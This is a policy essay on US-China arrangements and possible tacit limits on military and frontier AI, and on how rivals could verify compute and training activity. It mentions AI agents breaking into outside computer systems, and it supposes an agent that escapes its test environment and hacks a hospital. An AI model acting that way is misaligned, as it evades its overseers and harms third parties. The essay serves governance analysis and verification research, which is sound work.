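The Biden administration had already adopted the limit in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States jointly made a similar promise the same year. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match it. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva that month but announced no agreement. In July Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi's agreement in Lima four months later was therefore a small diplomatic success for Washington.

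Russia has not made a comparable promise. It inherited from the Soviet Union a system called Perimeter, which was meant to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to most accounts, a crew in a bunker would have to take the final step to launch, but Russia has revealed little about how the system works today. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined any of these statements either.

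The Chinese, Russian and American leaders could easily have extended the promise when they met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" but does not mention AI. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

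The Lima wording is also narrower than the American policy of 2022, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and produces a warning that enemy missiles will land in twelve minutes. The president may still make the decision, but has no time to check the warning. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. A government that automated Petrov's job and left the final order to its leader would still comply with the Lima statement.

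Nobody outside a government could check whether it was keeping to the statement. How states would launch their nuclear weapons is among their most closely guarded secrets. Even if a rival's inspectors could read the software, they would have to trust that nobody changed it after they left. According to the theory of repeated games, a limit should be very fragile if breaches may never be discovered.

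The Lima understanding may survive anyway, because neither government would gain much by cheating. Neither is known to have wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a leader who did so would give up the most important power a leader has. The main temptation would be the fear that an enemy might kill the leadership before it could respond, which drove the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. China could share that fear, but missiles on submarines and mobile launchers are a safer remedy.

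### What have governments said about autonomous weapons?

In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which sets out its preferred rules for military AI. These rules cover autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise to review new weapons for compliance with the law, test them thoroughly, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

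The declaration is not legally binding and bans no weapon. Its first version included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other states endorsed the text that November. The Pentagon's own rules are similarly flexible, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can mean that a commander approves an area and a type of target, and the weapon finds the individual targets.

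In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, although not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that it could accept the ban and still build and use almost any autonomous weapon it was likely to want. To count, a weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army would have little use for a weapon that it could not stop and that might attack its own soldiers.

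So the American declaration regulates weapons without banning any, and the Chinese proposal would ban weapons that nobody is likely to build. The two governments have at times declined to sign even weak joint statements. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a conference on military AI in Spain signed a set of non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not.

The United Nations has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, and an expert group has met in Geneva since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so any major military power can block a treaty. In 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted for that resolution but against its successor a year later. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling autonomous weapons politically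 unacceptable and demanding a ban, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026).

### Do machines already choose targets in Ukraine?

Most attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine began as remotely piloted aircraft. The pilot watched a video feed, picked a target and steered the drone into it. Both armies learned to jam the radio link, and the jamming is usually strongest close to the target. Engineers responded with software that guides the drone over the last few hundred metres. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows and strikes it even if the link fails. Once the link has failed, the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

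A drone that also finds the vehicle itself is a short step from there. In 2023 the Ukrainian company behind the Saker Scout drone said the drone had carried out some attacks without an operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets using an onboard computer. Outsiders have difficulty checking either claim, and both sources had a motive for making them, since companies like to advertise their products and intelligence services like to publicise an enemy's misconduct. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish whether those drones had killed anyone.

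Human pilots still seem to choose most targets in Ukraine, but there is little sign that this reflects a mutual limit. Recognition software confuses decoys with real vehicles, and the two armies use much of the same equipment, so a drone that chooses its own targets may attack its own side. Human pilots are also cheaper than one might expect, since a few weeks of training can be enough. Autonomy is one way around jamming, but both armies have found another, connecting the drone to its pilot by a long optical fibre. The fibre keeps a human in control until impact, but the armies adopted it because nobody can jam it.

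Jon Elster's test for telling cooperation from habit is whether a state regrets its own restraint when the other side does not return it. This test also suggests that Russia and Ukraine have no tacit understanding to limit automation. Ukraine does not appear to have held back in the hope that Russia would do the same. Neither army has accused the other of betraying an understanding, and each has tried to copy whatever worked.

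A limit here would also be hard to define. Schelling thought that an unspoken limit must differ in kind from the alternatives, as "no gas" did. Many designs fall between a drone that follows the tank its pilot marked and one that picks a tank from a group, and they may differ by only a few lines of software. The wreckage would seldom show which design it was. "No machine may choose a target" would not be a familiar line either, because armed forces have used weapons that choose their own targets for decades. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and many warships carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

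In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a different line, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This ban would at least leave out the naval guns. But most military vehicles have people inside them, and if a drone were allowed to attack a truck but not its driver on foot, the enemy could hardly see that it was following a rule.

### The summit of September 2026

Washington and Beijing began discussing frontier AI later than military AI. President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI between their governments, which South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described as a way to manage risks such as misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that these would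 be the two governments' first AI talks under Trump. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that American officials at preparatory talks proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. AI agents from American companies had recently broken into outside computer systems, which made the proposal easier to explain.

Neither Trump nor Xi came to Washington in September promising to build less AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quoted Trump as saying that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

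The White House then published the American account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) on 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the relevant sentences from both, which differ in only a few words.

| | White House | State Council |
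|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The substance is the same, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House had also announced that both leaders agreed to use its term. The Chinese government's English text the next day did not use it. Perhaps Xi was only being polite, or agreed to something less definite than the White House reported. Either way, an American account of what he accepted is not always a reliable guide to what China itself will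 say.

Neither text restricts what a country may build or use. The governments promised to talk and to set up a channel for rapid communication. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, did not want them to go further. Stan quoted his warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What Bessent announced in November

In New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had prepared the September agreement, described the next steps. According to his prepared remarks, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue was meant to protect against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release"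 and compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

Six weeks after the summit, the incident channel was apparently still not working. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said the two countries were establishing it. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a report in the Brazilian magazine Veja, said on the day of the Shenzhen summit that officials still had to settle the details.

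It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the leaders would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, and they did discuss AI there on 19 November. Their hour-long meeting also covered trade, energy and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session between AI officials, an agreed text on AI or an opening date for the channel.

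The only new limit to emerge from Shenzhen was one that Bessent described on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He also phrased the limit in two other ways, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

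A rule requiring human involvement could apply to any military decision, only to major actions, or only to launching a major operation. Under the first version, a drone may not choose to attack a tank by itself. Under the second, it probably may, because attacking one tank is hardly a major action. Under the third, a general could order an offensive and then send thousands of autonomous drones to find their own targets. That version would change almost nothing, since no government is known to want a machine to decide when it goes to war.

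According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Frudd's (2026) *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* notes that the White House did not reply when The Epoch Times asked for more detail. Xi's published words were more general. Veja, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported him as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to prevent risks from AI and keep it "always under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

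Trump's account was vague as well. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and had told Fox News after the summit that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed global rules that might control or stifle the technology. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can oppose global rules and still want an arrangement with one rival, but they leave other officials and Beijing unsure which guardrails he means.

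### What counts as an incident?

The White House has not said what would count as an incident, as Stan pointed out. The American proposal before the summit was limited to threats to national security, but the published texts contain no such restriction. Three examples show why the definition matters:

- An AI agent at an American company escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company may know about this days before any official does.
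- Hackers in China use a Chinese model to attack an American electricity network. Beijing may not know who they are, or may know and deny it.
- A Chinese naval drone misidentifies an American ship and fires. Both governments know at once and need to talk within minutes.

The first case requires a rule that companies report to their own government, and someone there to decide whether to pass the report on. The second requires evidence that the attacked country may not want to share, because it could reveal how much its intelligence services can detect. According to Frudd, when Bessent was asked on CNBC how the United States and China could cooperate and compete at once, he said that any AI-based attack comes from "the Chinese models". If his officials assume the same, they may take a warning from Beijing as an admission that China was responsible.

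The third case would fall to the armed forces, and neither government has said whether its military would use the channel. Bessent runs the US Treasury, and his counterpart in the preparatory talks was He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade negotiations. Such officials can reach their leaders quickly, but they do not command ships, and Chinese officials have let earlier hotlines ring for hours while they waited for instructions.

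In a short 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the explosion of a nuclear weapon. They also promised to give warning if their radars detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war, or if they planned to test missiles beyond their own territory in the other's direction. The text was clear enough for officials to know when they had to call. But the two countries had already been through several crises and knew what they were afraid of, whereas there is still little experience with dangerous AI incidents.

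A state also has reasons not to report that it has lost control of a system, since doing so would reveal to its rival what the system can do and how badly its developers guard it. The channel is probably most useful to a government that fears its rival will mistake an accident for an attack, because that government gains by calling first.

### What do analysts on each side expect?

Chinese analysts have generally expected the talks to follow the trade negotiations. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted in May that the trade teams were coordinating AI matters because they already met often and had a stable way to communicate. Diplomats and science officials had run the 2024 talks in Geneva. The analysts predicted that the new dialogue would focus on export controls and the governance of AI models. In a later article, Fudan University (2026) still called the long-term prospects for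 cooperation "promising".

Other Chinese commentators were more suspicious. Before the September summit, some argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was winning the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). After Shenzhen, the trade scholar Cui Fan expressed a milder suspicion in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He thought the United States wanted the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological lead. Bessent had himself said on CNBC that America must stay ahead.

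Specialists based in America have also been cautious. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina, describes the promise of the channels announced in May as uncertain. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. He supported human control but thought that, without clear limits on which decisions it covers, commanders under pressure would come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. He thought nobody had yet worked out concrete cases of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he wanted governments to "do this homework before paying a terrible price".

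Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials, retired officers and scholars for unofficial talks on AI and national security. Two of the organisers, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, wrote in 2020 that the participants had discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons. In 2024 Brookings published a glossary of AI terms from the dialogue for both sides. The glossary is a modest result for five years' work, but it is useful because a limit on "autonomous" weapons means little if the word covers different machines in English and Chinese. The participants can also try out ideas that officials would find risky to raise, though they cannot commit their governments to anything.

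### What has either government given up?

| Limit or arrangement | Type | What the United States or China gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Agreed informally | Nothing either is known to have wanted |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Declared by the United States and its partners | No American weapon |
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons, 2018 | Declared by China | No useful weapon, on its own definition |
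| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed informally | Officials' time and perhaps some information |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Agreed orally, by the American account | Nothing so far |

None of these is a tacit understanding. The practice in Ukraine comes closest in form, because it is conduct without any declaration, but each army seems to have its own reasons for it.

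The Lima statement can be useful even though it required neither country to give anything up. If an American or Chinese general proposes automating a nuclear launch, opponents in his own government could cite it. It also gives both countries familiar wording, and Schelling's experiments suggest that rivals in a hurry tend to settle on something they both already know. But it is not evidence that either government would hold back from something it wanted because it expected the other to do the same.

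American military plans suggest that the oral agreement from Shenzhen has not yet changed anything either. Frudd reported that in September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to protect human judgment in military uses of AI have not passed. According to Liao, China's army is pursuing faster decisions for its own reasons. If either government ordered its military to cancel or redesign a weapon that its officers wanted, that would be much better evidence of restraint than another statement about human control.

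Trump delayed tougher limits on computer chip exports to China before the summit, telling reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But on 16 November his administration announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

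## Where could an unwritten limit on frontier AI be drawn, and would a breach be seen?

The arrangements Washington and Beijing have announced do not limit how capable an AI model may become or how a country may develop one. To settle on such a limit without negotiating, the two governments would need a line that each could recognise on its own, that differed from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree, and that left each with enough of what it wants from AI. Five candidates are worth testing: a ceiling on the compute used to train a model, a ban on hidden or hardened data centres, a ban on AI research without people, human control over nuclear launches, and a ban on attempts to build superintelligence. Whether any of them could work depends largely on what a rival can see.

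### What a rival can see

Large data centres are difficult to hide because they turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares ways of finding them. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site of 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and sheds its heat through tall cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site of 1,000 has chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket. A site of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

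Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most sites of 10,000 or more if nobody is trying to hide them. That figure depends on a single open study, in which a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But they do not think a rival could rule out a deliberately concealed site, even one of between 10,000 and 100,000.

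A hidden site of that size would need a hidden power supply. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a determined state might be able to power such a site secretly.

Chip purchases can also be traced. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total because it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because nobody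 keeps formal records of them.

American companies also publish a good deal that Beijing can read. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its filing shows commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Each side can also test the models that the other releases. A released model shows what its developer could do when it finished the model, but that evidence may be some months out of date.

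### What a rival cannot see

A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one for customers, which is known as inference. A fast power meter could show the difference. In the usual method of training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes software that looks for this pattern in readings taken at least twice a second. Against most attempts at concealment, it detected training in at least three-quarters of the five-minute periods tested, so an operator could hardly disguise a run that lasted for weeks. Some other kinds of work produce a similar pattern and would cause false alarms. More importantly, the meter has to be installed at the site, and a state that wanted to cheat would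 not allow it.

Even a perfect meter would not show why a company was training a model, which algorithms it was using, or how its staff used the result. A model being tested inside a company may be well ahead of anything on sale. Spies could find out some of this. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state hacking organisations of more than a thousand people that can run operations for years. But failing to find a breach does not prove that none occurred, and a government that learns of one through spying may be unable to say so without exposing its source.

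Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that limiting AI is harder than nuclear arms control, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and a developer that secretly continues while the others pause may take the lead.

### A ceiling on training compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs. A ceiling on training compute would let states keep using the models they already have, and it would restrict an activity that currently needs thousands of chips, usually in large buildings.

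Any numerical limit is a matter of degree. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing international limits on AI, and four of them name an absolute ceiling. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and two at 10^27, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest. If specialists who want a ceiling and read each other's work have not agreed on one, two governments that are not discussing the matter probably won't either. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to decide which developers have extra duties, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. Both numbers are familiar, but Beijing has no particular reason to expect Washington to pick either.

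The height of the ceiling also determines how small a site could be and still breach it. The table shows roughly how long a run would take if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
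| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |

A state could exceed the lowest ceiling within a month at a site that looks like a hospital from above. Exceeding the highest ceiling within a year would take nearly 100,000 chips, which are much harder to hide, but that ceiling also permits far more capable models.

A fixed ceiling on training compute would not stay useful for long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose two states set the ceiling at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs today. At the slower rate, such a model would fit under the ceiling in about two years, and at the faster rate in about seven months. The states would have to keep lowering the ceiling together, which is hard to imagine without talking. Developers can also make an existing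 model more capable by letting it work on each problem for longer, which a ceiling on training would not prevent.

A state might also spread a training run across many small sites, none of which looked suspicious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit where Barnett also works, wants an international halt to frontier AI. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such a network would be hard to keep secret because it would need tens of thousands of sites, and some of the technicians who set them up would probably talk. This is plausible, but MIRI is describing a treaty that registers existing chips, protects whistleblowers and allows inspectors to demand access, and an unwritten limit would have none of these provisions.

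### No hidden or hardened data centres

A rule that large data centres must stay in the open would restrict only secrecy, so a state could follow it and still build whatever AI it liked. The distinction between hidden and open also seems to be one of kind rather than degree. States already come close to following the rule, because it is cheaper to build a huge data centre above ground, next to a good power supply, than to bury one. The rule would therefore be easy to accept, but present practice is little evidence of whether either state would give up secrecy when it had a use for it.

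A state that wanted to hide a data centre would have several options. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only with great difficulty, because large runs require such frequent repairs. Repairs would be much easier in mines and excavated caverns. The simplest disguise is an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. Such a building might be easier to detect once it was running, but a rival would be much less likely to notice its construction.

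*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists several ways to look for such sites. Satellites can take infrared pictures, suppliers of specialised components can disclose their sales, and news reports or social media posts may reveal construction work. Pictures and public reports would help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites, but Baker and colleagues expect a well-hidden site with good security to be hard to find with such methods.

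A hardened data centre, one built to withstand attack, is easier to see but harder to interpret. Companies sometimes use strong buildings for ordinary reasons, as with a commercial data centre in a former nuclear shelter in Stockholm, and armies have their own reasons to use them. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, speculates that a fortified command complex near the Chinese capital might also house an AI project. He found no public evidence of large-scale computing there, but added that a government with such a project would hide the evidence. A government without such a project would find it hard to dispel that suspicion without letting foreigners into its command centre.

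States also have good reasons for some kinds of secrecy. A developer that guards its models badly may lose them to criminals or terrorists as well as to a rival state. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) discuss a world in which states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They think it would be stable only if each state could see the other's projects clearly. Security would have to keep out terrorists but let in foreign spies, and no government is likely to aim for that. A government could more easily leave its buildings visible while protecting the software inside. A rival would then know how much compute it had but not how it was using it.

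### Why automated research is a poor line

"No AI research without people" sounds almost as clear as "no gas". In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggested drawing a similar red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He thought this was the most credible route to superintelligence, that it would probably take months, and that a rival could detect it.

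Developers are approaching this line in small steps. Anthropic rates its research and development work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. The thousands of AIs in Hendrycks's red line are therefore already at work, but the work is not yet fully automated.

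The index is a rough measure because it covers one company, which compiled it from internal records such as chat messages and had its own models make the ratings. Figures published in November measure other things but are consistent with it. Anthropic told American regulators that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to its code in September, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers still used mainly as an assistant.

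A foreign government would know far less about the company than METR, which worked with it for eleven weeks and had access to staff and to results from unreleased models. Even with that access, METR could only estimate that the pace was between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate.

These figures contain no natural stopping point. A state that tolerated 26 per cent would have trouble explaining why 30 was too much. Full automation is at least an obvious end point, but the last step towards it could be very small. A supervisor who used to read each proposal might begin approving them unread, with no change to the building, the chips or the electricity bill, and the company could still say that a person was in charge.

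Better statistics would help only if companies supplied them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It warns that outsiders may be unable to detect or rule out an "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement) in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several new measures, including how a company divides its research spending between capital, such as computers, and people.

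Companies have reasons to withhold such information. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show others how to go faster. States would face the same difficulty, since the details that would best reassure a rival might also help it catch up.

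A company that stopped using AI to develop AI would also risk falling behind its rivals. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its internal use of Claude continuously speeds up its development and strengthens its lead. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that automating AI development is the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A government that wanted its companies to stay ahead would find it hard to make them stop this work.

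### Would an earlier line work better?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, made several of these objections before there was an index to illustrate them. It argues that the proposed red lines for AI are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. By the time a state has deployed automated researchers, it may be very close to a decisive advantage, and its rival would have to notice and respond almost at once. A state could also use salami tactics, approaching the line in small steps, since each new model speeds up AI research a little more. This last objection has held up well, because Claude's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months with no single event that Beijing could have called a crossing.

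The line could instead forbid any model capable of automating research, whether or not anyone used it that way, but MIRI doubts that this would be much clearer. A model that is better at programming is likely to be better at AI research too, even if its developers did not intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it tools or training it further. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. MAIM's proponents expect states to obtain inspections by threatening to act against dangerous projects. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot make a convincing threat about a line it needs inspections to monitor.

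MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, where a rival could most easily see a breach. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today.

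Drawing the line earlier would require states to give up much more, and MIRI accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of AI. A ban on new chip factories would also burden China more than the United States, because American export controls have given China a strong reason to build its own factories, while the United States can already buy from TSMC. Lines that would slow AI development seem to involve a trade-off. Drawing one later would require less sacrifice, at least at first, but breaches that would be easy to see under an early line would become nearly invisible.

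### Nuclear launches and superintelligence

Human control over nuclear launches is the clearest of the five candidates, since a person either makes the decision or does not. Both governments endorsed it in 2024 and gave up little by doing so, though neither could see if the other broke it. But it would not slow frontier AI, because a state could build superintelligence and still leave the launch order to its president.

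A ban on attempts at superintelligence would matter far more, but what counts as an attempt depends largely on intention. A company trying to build a better programming assistant may use the same chips, data and methods as one working towards superintelligence. Barnett and Scher point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Beijing could reasonably say that the attempt has already begun, while Washington could say that these companies are ordinary businesses.

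A ban of this kind therefore has to be turned into something inspectors can measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) attempts this with a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, and restrict research that could make the training limit obsolete. The research restrictions would be especially hard to check. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and thinks a secret programme might be detected when it recruited from the small group of people able to advance the field. If AI could do the research, though, there would be fewer researchers to interview and fewer whose recruitment might be noticed.

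### Which lines would need explicit talks?

Rivals could respect some of these lines up to a point without discussing them, but each leaves something that conduct alone cannot settle.

| Possible line | Different in kind? | What a rival could see unaided | What talks would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | No | Large sites, but not the size of a run | The number, when to lower it, and access for meters |
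| No hidden or hardened data centres | Partly | Most large sites that nobody has concealed | A list of sites, and inspections of doubtful ones |
| No AI research without people | Only at full automation | Almost nothing | What counts as human involvement, and access to company records |
| Human control over nuclear launches | Yes | Nothing | The meaning of "control" |
| No attempt at superintelligence | In the result, but not in the attempt | Very little | Nearly everything |
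| Limits on advanced chip factories | Partly | The factories and their suppliers | What the side that gives up more receives in return |

The most prominent appeal for explicit limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 ahead of the United Nations General Assembly. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits on AI that poses unacceptable risks. At a follow-up meeting in London that December, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what those limits might be, according to *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* by The Future Society, a non-profit that had helped launch the call. Participants suggested banning systems that continually rewrite their own internal settings, and AI models that communicate with each other in code. They admitted that any threshold for self-improvement would be arbitrary because the process had already begun.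 They also expected governments to claim national security exemptions, and thought that any universal red line on loss of control would first require the United States and China to coordinate.

Some of these rules are clear enough, but they concern how software behaves inside companies, which a rival cannot observe, so they would need negotiation and access. The call might still help states that are not negotiating, by making certain lines familiar to both sides. A single line would do this better than the meeting's seven categories of risk, which range from child safety to autonomous weapons, because two governments choosing separately from that list might well choose differently.

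Employees of AI companies have asked for talks too. About 1,300 of them signed a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic had called in June for a verifiable way to slow or pause development across companies and countries, arguing that a company that paused alone would only change who was in the lead. Both proposals depend on verification, so neither could work as a purely tacit limit.

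An agreement against secrecy would be a more modest start, and there is a good argument for reaching one early. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips made before tracking began. That stock grows each year without tracking. Barnett warns that governments that expect restrictions may hoard chips beforehand, and that widespread dispersal could be practically irreversible. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require purpose-built monitoring equipment and a data centre that both sides had checked and could trust with confidential calculations, which states could not set up just by watching each other with satellites.

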